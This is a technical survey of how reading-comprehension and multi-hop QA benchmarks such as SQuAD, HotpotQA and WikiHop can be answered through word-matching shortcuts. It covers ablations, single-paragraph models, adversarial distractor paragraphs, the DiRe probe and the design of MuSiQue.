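In the same sample, seven of the 30 easy SQuAD questions and three of the 30 hard ones had a single candidate answer, like the Sony question. Weighted by the sizes of the two subsets, that is roughly 21% of SQuAD. A reader can answer these questions by knowing what type of answer to look for, without working out what the passage says about it. The annotators assumed that the reader knows this type from the whole question, and the first word alone is often not enough to identify it.

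### Removing one skill at a time

In 2019, Sugawara and colleagues studied which skills a benchmark requires, rather than which questions are hard. They listed twelve skills that reading might involve and, for each one, designed an edit, called an ablation, that removes the information the skill depends on. For example, putting the words of each sentence in random order prevents a reader from using grammar. They trained BERT-large on the ordinary version of ten datasets and tested it on the edited versions. For the edit that replaces words with codes, they trained it on edited text too.

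The inference is deliberately one-sided:

- If the model answers a question correctly before and after the edit, the question can be answered without the skill.
- If the model answers correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, nothing follows about the question. Another model might manage without the skill.

The claim is that a way of answering exists, so one success is enough to prove it, while a failure shows only that this model did not find one. The table gives the scores on two datasets and the average share of the original score that the model kept across all ten.

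| Edit | SQuAD, F1 | RACE, accuracy | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 68.8 | 100% |
| Keep only the question word in the question | 15.2 | 56.7 | 53.2% |
| Keep only function words ("the", "of", "and") in the passage | 17.4 | 43.2 | 51.4% |
| Keep only content words in the passage | 80.7 | 62.0 | 89.2% |
| Replace all words with part-of-speech codes | 61.2 | 26.1 | 47.4% |
| Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | 68.5 | 52.1 | 69.6% |
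| Shuffle all the words of the passage | 35.9 | 51.7 | 61.6% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 | 78.5% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 90.3 | 66.8 | 95.4% |
| Replace numbers with random ones | 89.5 | 67.8 | 97.2% |
| Drop logical words ("not", "every", "if") | 91.0 | 67.7 | 98.7% |
| Drop pronouns | 91.2 | 68.3 | 99.1% |
| Drop causal words ("because", "therefore") | 91.2 | 68.2 | 99.6% |

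The part-of-speech test is the clearest demonstration of word matching. Sugawara and colleagues replaced each word with a code for its part of speech and a number, using the same code wherever the word occurred in a passage and its question. In the question about the Virgin Mary at Lourdes, "Virgin Mary" became "noun7 noun8" and "appear" became "verb4". The passage had the same codes, and the model correctly answered "noun27 noun28 noun29", which stood for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". The model had a vocabulary of 248 symbols and could not know what any of the words meant, yet it scored 61.2 F1 on SQuAD. It scored at chance on RACE and MCTest, because the answer options there share few words with the passage. The researchers took this as a sign that multiple-choice datasets may demand more understanding, although by their own rule a model's failure cannot establish that.

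The researchers themselves showed that a model's failure on altered text is weak evidence that the questions need the missing information. BERT-large scored 35.9 on SQuAD when the words of each passage were fully shuffled, but 68.0 after it was trained on passages shuffled the same way. Retraining also raised its score for words shuffled within sentences from 62.1 to 82.4. Averaged over the ten datasets, the retrained models kept 92.5% of the original score with content words only, 91.8% with shuffled sentences and 80.1% with fully shuffled passages.

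The four edits at the bottom of the table barely lower scores, but they also remove very little text. SQuAD passages contain 1.4 causal words on average, and a third contain none. Deleting "because" also leaves both the cause and the effect in the text. These rows are therefore weak evidence that the questions require no causal or logical reasoning.

The averages also need correcting, because they measure the share of the whole score that the model kept, including answers that never depended on the passage. BERT-large scored 40.3% on the harder ARC questions with no passage and 52.7% with it, so the passage contributed 12.4 points. With shuffled sentences it scored 46.4%, which is 88% of the original score but keeps only 6.1 of those 12.4 points, or about half. On MCTest the same correction lowers the figure from 80% to 69%. On the five extractive datasets, which have no options to guess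 from, the model kept an average of 69% of its score without any correction. For these datasets, the team moved words in blocks as long as the reference answer, so that the answer stayed in one piece. This may have helped the model, because other names and phrases could still be split.

### Whether people can read the scrambled text

A question is simply easy if a person can also answer it from the edited passage, but if only the model can, the model has probably found a cue that people miss. For 20 SQuAD and 20 RACE questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, the team judged whether the edited passage still gave a reader reasonable grounds for the answer.

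| Edit | SQuAD: people | SQuAD: model | RACE: people | RACE: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Part-of-speech codes | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| All words shuffled | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |

On SQuAD, people and the model are close, and with 20 questions most of the differences mean little. Neither needs grammar to answer most of these questions. On RACE, the model answered 75% of the questions from fully shuffled passages, while people found grounds for answering only 30%. In one example, the passage describes a Florida teacher who starts his class by calling up each pupil for praise and a high-five, and the question is what we can learn about him. The shuffled version is unreadable, but the model still chose "He praises his students one by one." The scattered words "admiration",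 "congratulation" and "individually" may have been enough, or the model may have exploited something in the options. A single correct answer also proves less on a multiple-choice test, because the model may have guessed.

### Models that can put the words back in order

If readers can restore the information removed from a text, a correct answer doesn't show that the information was unnecessary. Sugawara's team found that people could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions examined, but did not need them to answer any of those questions. They judged that almost none of the shuffled text could be restored.

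Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, argue that models often seem indifferent to word order largely because the original order can be recovered from the scrambled words. They trained a model to unscramble sentences, and it restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one order makes sense, but only 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", where either name could come first. They then scrambled the inputs of RoBERTa on seven tasks and checked whether its answers changed. When RoBERTa judged whether a film review was positive, its answers stayed the same regardless of the scrambling. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, its answers became much less stable when the original order was hard to recover. Models' tolerance of scrambled text in reading benchmarks may therefore come partly from sentences in which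 word order is redundant.

Some evidence suggests that models don't silently unscramble what they read. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, gave language models science questions together with the two facts needed to answer each one. Shuffling the words of the facts made little difference to accuracy, but when asked to restore the original sentences, LLaMA 2 succeeded only 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%. The facts did matter, at least for LLaMA 2, whose 13-billion-parameter version scored 55% without them and 90% when it had them and its examples included a worked deduction. It was using the words of the facts and not their order, and removing the words that the facts shared with the answer lowered its accuracy by 15 points.

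With stronger models, scrambling may no longer hide anything. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters inside every word, which is much harsher on a model than moving whole words. They used recent news questions that the models were unlikely to have memorised, and they corrected for guessing:

- share kept = (accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) ÷ (accuracy with normal text − accuracy with random letters)

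GPT-4 kept 87.8% by this measure, and when asked to restore the sentences, it removed over 95% of the errors. In 2019, a high score on scrambled text was fair evidence that a question did not need the missing information, but it is not evidence of that for a model that can rebuild the passage.

Current models can still use text whose words are out of order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that when models answered problems from a 2025 mathematics competition using written-out reasoning with its words shuffled, accuracy was between 62% and 90%. When random words replaced the originals, accuracy was at most 2.67%, about the same as with no reasoning. A model with only pretraining did as well on shuffled words as its instruction-trained version, so this ability does not come from the later training. A question tests word order only if the order decides the answer, as in "Sam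 beats John", and few questions in the reading benchmarks depend on such sentences.

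## Multi-hop questions answered from one paragraph

SQuAD could not show whether a system can combine facts from different texts, because most of its questions need only one sentence. Researchers built two multi-hop datasets to test this ability, WikiHop in 2017 and HotpotQA in 2018. In 2019, three teams reported that a system could answer many of their questions from a single paragraph, and often from a single sentence.

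### Building WikiHop and HotpotQA

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, wanted systems that could connect findings from separate texts, for example to discover that two drugs interact when the evidence lies in different papers about the proteins involved. They built QAngaroo, which consists of a small dataset of drug questions and a larger one, WikiHop, with 51,318 questions from Wikipedia. BiDAF answered QAngaroo's citizenship questions almost as well without the person's name as with it.

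A WikiHop question is a database fact with the answer removed, such as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai. A program made the questions in four steps:

1. Take a fact from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and discard it if the article on its subject already states the answer.
2. Start at that article and follow links to other articles, in chains of up to three.
3. Collect every entity along the way that has the right type for an answer. These become the options.
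4. Keep the question if the right answer is among them, and use the opening paragraphs of the articles visited as the passage.

The article on the gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea but not India. The article on Mumbai places the city in India, while the one on the Arabian Sea also names Pakistan, Iran and Somalia, which become wrong answer options.

Welbl and his colleagues looked for shortcuts before they released the data. In their first version, a program that looked only at which articles were present scored 74.6%. If the article on London was there, for example, the answer was probably the United Kingdom. They discarded questions with such giveaways, which cut the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738 and the program's score to 36.7%. They also asked crowd workers whether each fact followed from one document or needed several. Of the facts that the documents supported,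 the workers judged that 44.1% needed only one document. One question, for instance, asks for Witold Cichy's country of citizenship, and one document calls him a Polish footballer. Welbl and his colleagues therefore also made a smaller test set of questions that the workers had judged to need several documents.

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, thought questions made from a database were too uniform, so they paid crowd workers to write 112,779 questions. Each worker saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and had to write a question that required both. For most questions, one article links to the other, as in the bridge question "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader has to identify the singer as Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then find his birthday. The remaining questions compare two similar things, as in "Who has played for more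 NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?"

In the standard version of the test, a system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the supporting paragraphs that the worker saw. The other eight are distractors, which a program picked from Wikipedia by their TF-IDF similarity to the question. In the open-domain version, a system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million.

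Yang and colleagues also identified the workers who mostly wrote questions answerable from one paragraph, and used those workers' 18,089 questions only for training. They did the same with the 60% of the remaining questions that their own model answered with high confidence, so the development and test sets contain only questions it could not answer that confidently. They read 100 of these and judged that only 6% could be answered from one of the two paragraphs. Their model scored 59.0 F1 on the test set, and people scored 91.4 on a sample.

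The workers could make sure that a question drew on both paragraphs, but they never saw the distractors, so they could not make sure that a reader given all ten paragraphs would need both to answer it.

### A model that cannot link paragraphs

Sewon Min, whose team had counted the sentences that SQuAD questions need, tested this with a model that is unable to link paragraphs however much training it receives. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, call it single-paragraph BERT. It answers a question in four steps:

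1. It pairs the question with each of the ten paragraphs and reads the ten pairs separately, so nothing in one paragraph can affect how it reads another.
2. For each pair, it finds the most probable answer phrase and computes four scores, for the answer being a phrase, "yes", "no" or absent from the paragraph.
3. It chooses the paragraph with the lowest "absent" score.
4. From that paragraph it returns the phrase, "yes" or "no", whichever scored highest.

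One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. The reader is meant to learn from one supporting paragraph that the reserve protects bonobo apes, and from the other that the bonobo was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

The eight distractors describe other places, including nature reserves in France and the Caribbean, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and two small islands. The program chose them because they share words such as "Réserve Naturelle" with the question. None of them is about an animal, so a model that looks for an animal with a former name finds only one candidate, without having to identify the reserve in the question. The distractors make it harder to find the paragraph about that reserve, but the shortcut skips that paragraph.

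Single-paragraph BERT scored 67.08 F1, close to the best systems on the public leaderboard in March 2019. The table gives F1 for both versions of the test. The scores for single-paragraph BERT are from the development set and the others are from the hidden test set. This probably matters little, since BiDAF's F1 on the standard version differed by less than a point between the two sets.

| System | Ten paragraphs | All of Wikipedia |
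|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 58.99 | 32.89 |
| GRN | 66.71 | 36.48 |
| Single-paragraph BERT | 67.08 | 38.40 |
| QFE | 68.06 | 38.06 |
| DFGN + BERT | 68.49 | not given |
| DecompRC | 69.63 | 40.65 |
| BERT Plus | 69.76 | not given |
| Cognitive Graph | not given | 48.87 |

Min and colleagues then cut each question to five tokens, starting from the question word, much as Sugawara and colleagues had done with other datasets. The bonobo question would become "What is the former name". The model still had an F1 of 52.13, which was 78% of its original score.

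A system that cannot link paragraphs scored 67.08 F1, within three points of the best score, so a score in the high sixties was no evidence of multi-hop reasoning. The score doesn't mean that one paragraph settles 67.08% of the questions, because F1 gives partial credit and a model that has narrowed the answer to two or three candidates will sometimes guess right. It also doesn't show that DecompRC or BERT Plus skipped the linking step.

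### People with one paragraph missing

Min and colleagues also tested graduate students in natural language processing on 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another saw nine, without the supporting paragraph that leads to the answer, and scored 82.06. In the bonobo example, the second group would not have seen the paragraph on the Lomako reserve.

The team then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

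| Category | Share | Example (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Written as a single-hop question | 8% | When did the band Poison release a certain album? |
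| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% | |

The Hefferline question needs both paragraphs because the distractors mention several universities. A reader can answer the Corliss Archer question from one paragraph because only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post. Kaiser Ventures has only one founder, so a reader can ignore the question's description of him.

With a sample of 100, the true share of multi-hop questions could be from about 19% to 36%. The human scores suggest that either 27% is too high or people are good at guessing. The students with nine paragraphs would have lost about 24 points if they had failed every multi-hop question, but they lost only five. They may have picked the most likely of two or three universities, or already known some of the answers. The two groups were also different people, so part of the gap may be chance.

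By this sorting, 34% of the bridge questions in Min's sample (redundant evidence plus single-hop) need only one paragraph whatever the distractors are, while Yang estimated that only 6% of questions do. Yang's team probably asked which facts the question refers to. The Kaiser question refers to a fact about shipbuilding that only the other paragraph confirms, but a reader can name the founder without confirming it.

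How much these categories matter depends on what the benchmark is for. Answering the Kaiser question from one paragraph is ordinary good reading, and the mistake is counting it as a multi-hop question. The 35% with weak distractors may well require two steps, and a reader who skips one gets the right answer only because the other paragraphs contain no competing answer. With better distractors, the same questions could be a fair multi-hop test.

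### Comparison questions

Questions that compare two things are harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues wrote rules to sort these questions automatically by the kind of comparison.

| Category | Share | Example | Single-paragraph BERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 45% | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 54.46 |
| Depends on the facts | 36% | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 56.16 |
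| Single-hop | 17% | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 70.54 |

The magazine question needs only one paragraph if that paragraph shows that one of the two is not a magazine. Reading about either man is enough to answer the question about the writers, since if that man was not from England, the answer must be the other. Yang's team noticed this problem when designing the dataset. They gave "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" as an example of a question to avoid, and had workers write yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

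Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so a score of about 55 is close to chance. These questions make up 21% of the development set (Jiang and Bansal, 2019, *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*). Averaging the F1 scores for the three categories of comparison question gives about 58, so single-paragraph BERT must have scored about 70 on bridge questions to reach 67.08 overall. Almost all the evidence of shortcuts in HotpotQA therefore concerns bridge questions, and comparison questions are a better test of combining two facts.

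### Searching all of Wikipedia

Single-paragraph BERT's F1 fell to 38.40 when the system had to search the whole of Wikipedia, mostly because the search missed relevant paragraphs. The bonobo paragraph, for example, shares few words with the question, which never mentions bonobos, so TF-IDF is likely to miss it. Weak distractors should still matter less in this version, because Wikipedia describes many animals with former names and many actresses with government posts.

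Min and colleagues separated the two causes by changing what the model had to read:

| Paragraphs | F1 |
|---|---|
| Two supporting, eight distractors | 67.08 |
| Top 10 from the search | 38.40 |
| Top 500 from the search | 39.12 |
| Top 500 from the search, plus the two supporting paragraphs | 53.12 |

With 500 paragraphs, the model's F1 was 14 points higher when the supporting paragraphs were guaranteed to be included. That higher score was 79% of its F1 with ten paragraphs, so the shortcut still worked for most of the questions it could answer, even with 500 distractors chosen by word overlap. The open-domain version requires something like a second step, because a system has to learn about the bonobo before it can search for it. However, a low score on that version may only reflect a poor search engine.

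### One sentence, or no passage

In parallel work, Chen and Durrett split the passage more finely, into sentences. Their models score how likely each sentence is to contain the answer, using only that sentence and the question, and choose the highest-scoring one. The simpler model compresses the sentence and the question separately and compares the results. The stronger one compares them word by word, using BiDAF's method.

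| Dataset | Random sentence | Simpler model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |

One HotpotQA question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is supposed to learn first that the company is the Oberoi Group. But one sentence in the passage, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", repeats most of the question's words, so a model can find it without using any information about the family.

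These percentages probably overstate how many questions can be answered from one sentence, because the test counts any sentence that contains the answer as correct, and finding such a sentence is easier than answering the question. For the Hanging Gardens question, the sentence listing the countries around the Arabian Sea would count because India is among them, although it doesn't mention the gardens and also lists three wrong options. Chen and Durrett expected sentences with several plausible answers to be a minority in HotpotQA.

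They then removed the passage, so that a model was given only the question and the answer options. On WikiHop's development set it scored 59.70%, above one published system that read the documents (56.00%) and five points below the best they list, Entity-GCN (64.80%). Welbl's team had tested a cruder method, always choosing the option that was most often right for that kind of question, which scored 38.8%. They had filtered out the shortcuts they thought of, but a trained model could still exploit others. In one example, only one option, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is an organisation that could employ the person in question. The options were supposed to be of the same type, but the program that chose them evidently did not check this strictly enough.

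The result applies to WikiHop with its real names. Welbl and his co-authors also released a masked version, which replaces every option with an arbitrary code that changes from question to question, so a model that sees only the options has no clue to the answer. In that version, choosing the option that was most often right scored 12.0%, about the same as guessing, while BiDAF, which reads the text, scored 54.5%.

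Chen and Durrett tested how much the format mattered by turning HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, adding nine random names and phrases from the passage to the right answer. Guessing would score 10%. The model with no passage scored 68.01%, and a version of BiDAF that read all ten paragraphs scored only 70.01%. Random options are easy to rule out, so a well-made multiple-choice test would be harder. The BiDAF version scored 76.01% when they first trained it to mark answers in the text and only then gave it the options, apparently because it learned more from the text when there were no options to exploit.

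### Choosing harder distractors

In Min and colleagues' sample, weak distractors accounted for 35 of the 69 bridge questions that did not need both paragraphs, so better distractors might repair much of the dataset. To find them, Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs most similar to each question and kept the eight that single-paragraph BERT rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of the new distractors were among the original ones. In a stricter version, they first limited the candidates to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the supporting paragraphs. The table shows the model's F1 before and after retraining on the new distractors.

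| Test distractors | Trained on original distractors | Trained on new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Chosen to mislead the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Chosen to mislead the model, same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The team picked the distractors that misled this particular model, and selecting them that way would lower any model's score, so the fall in F1 to 46.84 does not show that the new distractors repaired the benchmark. Retraining brought the F1 back to 60.10. Because this model cannot link paragraphs, its recovery must come from cues within single paragraphs and from lucky guesses. The new distractors were still too weak to make both supporting paragraphs necessary.

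Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied these lessons in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates. They chose distractors by entity type and discarded the comparison templates that Min's rules classed as single-hop or dependent on the facts. A BERT model that reads one paragraph at a time scored 55.9 F1 on the new dataset and 64.6 on HotpotQA. They took this lower score as confirmation that their questions require multi-hop reasoning.

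The way they split the data suggests a less favourable reading. They ran the same kind of model on all the questions and moved the 154,878 it solved, 80% of the total, into the training set. The score of 55.9 presumably comes from the remaining questions, which such a model had already failed to answer. This filtering seems to have added more to the test's difficulty than the templates and distractors did.

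### Fake paragraphs

Jiang and Bansal wrote distractors instead of searching for them. They had read 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that 26 could be answered without the first step. One asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, voted the father of goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. No distractor mentions an IFFHS vote for anyone else that year, so a reader can find the answer by looking for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father.

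The AddDoc procedure creates a paragraph that fits the shortcut but not the question. In one example, the question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. According to one supporting paragraph, he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and according to the other, that company has its headquarters in Mumbai.

1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer, and replace the answer with a similar word. "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi".
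2. Replace the paragraph's title wherever it occurs with a random title from elsewhere in the dataset. Tata Consultancy Services becomes Valencia Street Circuit, which is now an Indian technology company based in Delhi.
3. If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting paragraph, replace that too, so that nothing connects the fake company to Warrier.
4. Add a real paragraph that mentions the new title, so that a model cannot spot fakes by their unfamiliar names.

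The new paragraphs replace ordinary distractors, so the total stays at ten. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered questions and found no fake paragraph that gave a second valid answer.

They tested the model that HotpotQA's builders had used, which reads all ten paragraphs together and could in principle link them. They also built a two-step version that looks first for the bridge entity and then for the answer. They trained each model with and without the extra task of marking the sentences that support the answer. The table gives exact-match scores on ordinary questions and on questions with fake paragraphs.

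| Model | Ordinary training: ordinary test | Ordinary training: fake paragraphs | Training with fakes: ordinary test | Training with fakes: fake paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-step, marks supporting sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, marks supporting sentences | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

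The one-step model's score fell by over a third on questions with fake paragraphs. In 96.3% of the cases where these paragraphs turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from one of them. This is direct evidence that the model was matching words, as with Jia and Liang's added sentences.

Training on examples with fake paragraphs recovered most of the loss, and the two-step model that also marked supporting sentences did almost equally well on both tests. It may have learned to check the bridge entity, but it could also have learned to look for pairs of similar paragraphs and choose the more natural one, because an AddDoc paragraph is a near copy of the supporting paragraph with an odd name inserted. Jiang and Bansal balanced the titles to guard against one such clue, and testing with eight fakes per answer paragraph instead of four lowered the two-step model's score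 by less than three points, but neither check rules out a cue that all the fakes share.

Distractors cannot fix some questions. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph contains both facts needed, that *The Babadook* was her debut and who produced it. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step vague, because "what government position" gives a model much less to match than "voted by the IFFHS in 1992".

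### The same tests on language models

AddDoc does not mislead large language models, which are usually tested without any training on HotpotQA. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) reports results for three openly available models. With the fake paragraphs added, F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral.

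The researchers then built fake paragraphs that form a complete alternative chain. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving combat game by Bally Midway. The real paragraphs lead from *Spy Hunter* to its remake by Adam Dawes. The fake ones describe a 1983 driving combat game by Atari and a 2003 remake of it by Jonathan Fields. Only the developer's name in the question rules out the fake chain, and GPT-4 answered Jonathan Fields.

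Fake paragraphs that formed a chain lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points when the passage contained four fake paragraphs. Bhuiya and colleagues checked 232 examples by hand and discarded 13 with contradictions. People had no difficulty with the remaining questions they tried. For most of the language models, two fake paragraphs that formed a chain did more damage than two unconnected ones, which suggests that the models follow chains but do not check every detail, a different failing from skipping the first step. GPT-4's score on ordinary HotpotQA questions did not reveal this weakness.

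Models from 2025 score higher still on HotpotQA. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, report an F1 of 81.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their own dataset rewrites questions from MuSiQue, a later multi-hop benchmark, so that the facts are invented, and adds false chains that branch off at each step. The same models scored 53.89 and 48.96 on it. Yun and colleagues caution that the datasets differ too much for a strict comparison, but a separate experiment measured the effect of each change on Gemini. With the original facts and only the supporting paragraphs, its F1 was 73.99. Invented facts lowered this by about twelve points to 62.02, and the false chains lowered it by fewer than five more, to 57.33.

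## Measuring how much a multi-hop score owes to shortcuts, and building harder questions

Single-paragraph BERT did well on HotpotQA without linking facts, but that result didn't show how much the leading models of 2019 also relied on shortcuts. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to estimate how much of any model's score could come from answering without linking facts. They then built MuSiQue, a dataset with fewer shortcuts, which researchers still use to test language models.

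### Disconnected reasoning

Their example is a question about which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. A model is meant to take the year from the first fact and use it to find the country in the second. But if India is the only country in the passage with an independence date, a model can find it without knowing when the Cold War began. It can also find the Cold War sentence separately by searching for those words. It would then pass HotpotQA's other test, identifying the supporting facts, without having connected them.

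Trivedi and colleagues call it disconnected reasoning when a model reaches the answer without using one supporting fact to find or use another. They claim only that good multi-hop reasoning requires connecting the facts, and do not define it further because the rest depends on the question.

### The DiRe probe

HotpotQA marks the two supporting paragraphs of every question, so an experimenter can remove them one at a time. The DiRe probe (short for disconnected reasoning) does this to a model that has already learned to answer HotpotQA questions:

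1. Remove one supporting paragraph, give the model the rest of the passage, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the other one, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and score it against the reference.
4. Compare this with the model's score on the same question with the full passage, and keep the lower score.

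The average of these lower scores is the part of the model's F1 that disconnected reasoning can account for:

- disconnected part = average of min(score on the probe, score with the full passage)
- remainder = score with the full passage − disconnected part

The model is never given both supporting paragraphs at once during the probe, so it cannot use one to find the other. In the Cold War example, it would probably answer "India" confidently when the Cold War paragraph is missing, and give a less confident answer when the India paragraph is missing. The probe keeps the more confident answer, "India", and the question counts towards the disconnected part. Because of the minimum in step 4, a question that the model gets right only when a paragraph is missing adds nothing to that part.

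When a question has more than two supporting facts, the experimenter divides them into two groups in every possible way and runs the procedure on each division. Three facts can be divided in three ways and four facts in seven. If the model succeeds on any division, the question counts as disconnected, even if the model linked the facts within a group.

Trivedi and colleagues checked the probe on a model that could not link paragraphs, a version of the 2019 language model XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. The model scored 67.4 F1 on HotpotQA and almost the same on the probe, as expected.

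The ordinary XLNet, which read all ten paragraphs together, scored 71.9. Disconnected reasoning accounted for 54.4 of those points, leaving only 17.5 for combining facts. An older recurrent network scored 60.2 and had about the same remainder, so nearly all of XLNet's advantage was on questions that disconnected reasoning can answer. On a stricter measure, which also requires a system to identify both supporting paragraphs, XLNet scored 14 points higher than the older network, but its remainder was only three points larger.

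### How to read the 17.5 points

The remainder counts only the questions that a model cannot answer when a paragraph is missing. A model that linked the facts in every question would still have a small remainder if it could also guess well. The graduate students in Min's experiment lost only about five points without the paragraph that leads to the answer. By a rough version of the same subtraction, they would get fewer points than XLNet for combining facts, but that would not show that they fail to combine them.

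Models can earn most of HotpotQA's points without linking paragraphs, so the rise from 60.2 to 71.9 is not evidence that they had become better at linking. It is still unknown whether XLNet linked the facts when it had both of them.

Removing a paragraph may also change how a model behaves. If this makes the model fail the probe for reasons unrelated to linking, the remainder will be too large. Trivedi and colleagues tried to rule this out by running the probe on XLNet before and after training it briefly on 1% or 5% of the altered questions, and the results hardly changed.

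Background knowledge biases the probe in the other direction. A model that has learned from its training data that the Cold War started in 1947 can match that year to India's independence even when the Cold War paragraph is missing. It has connected two facts, but the probe counts the question as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to the model. This bias matters much more for today's language models, which have learned far more facts than XLNet.

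### Testing whether a model notices a missing fact

If a model never connects the supporting facts, removing one of them should not change its answer. If the Cold War paragraph is missing but another paragraph mentions a war that started in 1950, a model that looks separately for a war and for a newly independent country will find both and answer "India", while a model that compares the years will find that they do not match.

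Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a test by making three versions of each question. The first lacks one supporting paragraph, the second lacks the other, and the third has both but lacks a random distractor, so that all three are equally long. The model has to judge whether each version contains enough information to answer the question, and answer it if so. If it misjudges any of the three, it scores zero for the question, so a model that always gives the same judgment scores zero on every question.

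They then measured how well disconnected reasoning could score on each form of the benchmark. They trained XLNet on passages with supporting paragraphs removed, rather than probing a finished model, so that it could learn whatever shortcuts were available. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new test. The sufficiency test also reduced disconnected reasoning more than Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs did. On a measure that combines the answer with the supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning scored 47 with fake paragraphs, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

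The test makes shortcuts less effective but does not eliminate them. The version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time scored 44.1, down from 67.4. It judged whether the paragraphs were sufficient to answer the question by counting those that looked relevant, which does not require connecting the information in them.

Some of the drop would be unfair if an irrelevant paragraph could substitute for the missing one. The team checked 115 questions with crowd workers and found such a substitute in only two. From this they estimated that people would lose about six points of exact match on the new test, compared with about 18 for the models.

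That check is hard to reconcile with Min's classification of bridge questions, in which 34% needed only one paragraph regardless of the distractors. The workers may have required two paragraphs to confirm every detail of the question. If so, the sufficiency test would penalize a reader who sensibly names the founder of Kaiser Ventures from one paragraph.

### When a shortcut beats doing the steps

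These tests repair a dataset after the fact. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, instead tried to write questions that force a model to do every step. They began with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a model gets one step right when it has the answers to the earlier steps, and let r be the probability that it gets the last step right without them. If the steps are independent, then

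- doing all k steps succeeds with probability at most p^k
- jumping to the last step succeeds with probability up to r, whatever k is

Doing the steps benefits a model only if r is less than p^k. This table gives p^k for models of different reliability.

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
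| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The F1 of a single-paragraph model roughly approximates r. On HotpotQA the team's own single-paragraph model scored 64.8, so r is about 0.65. A model that gets 80% of steps right would do no better by working through both steps (0.64) than by skipping to the last one (0.65). If r were 0.32, the same model would do better by working through every step, even on four-step questions (0.41), but a model that gets 70% of steps right would still do better on those questions by skipping to the last step (0.32 against 0.24). Adding steps therefore makes a benchmark harder for a model that does them, but the shortcut stays as easy as before unless the designers also lower r.

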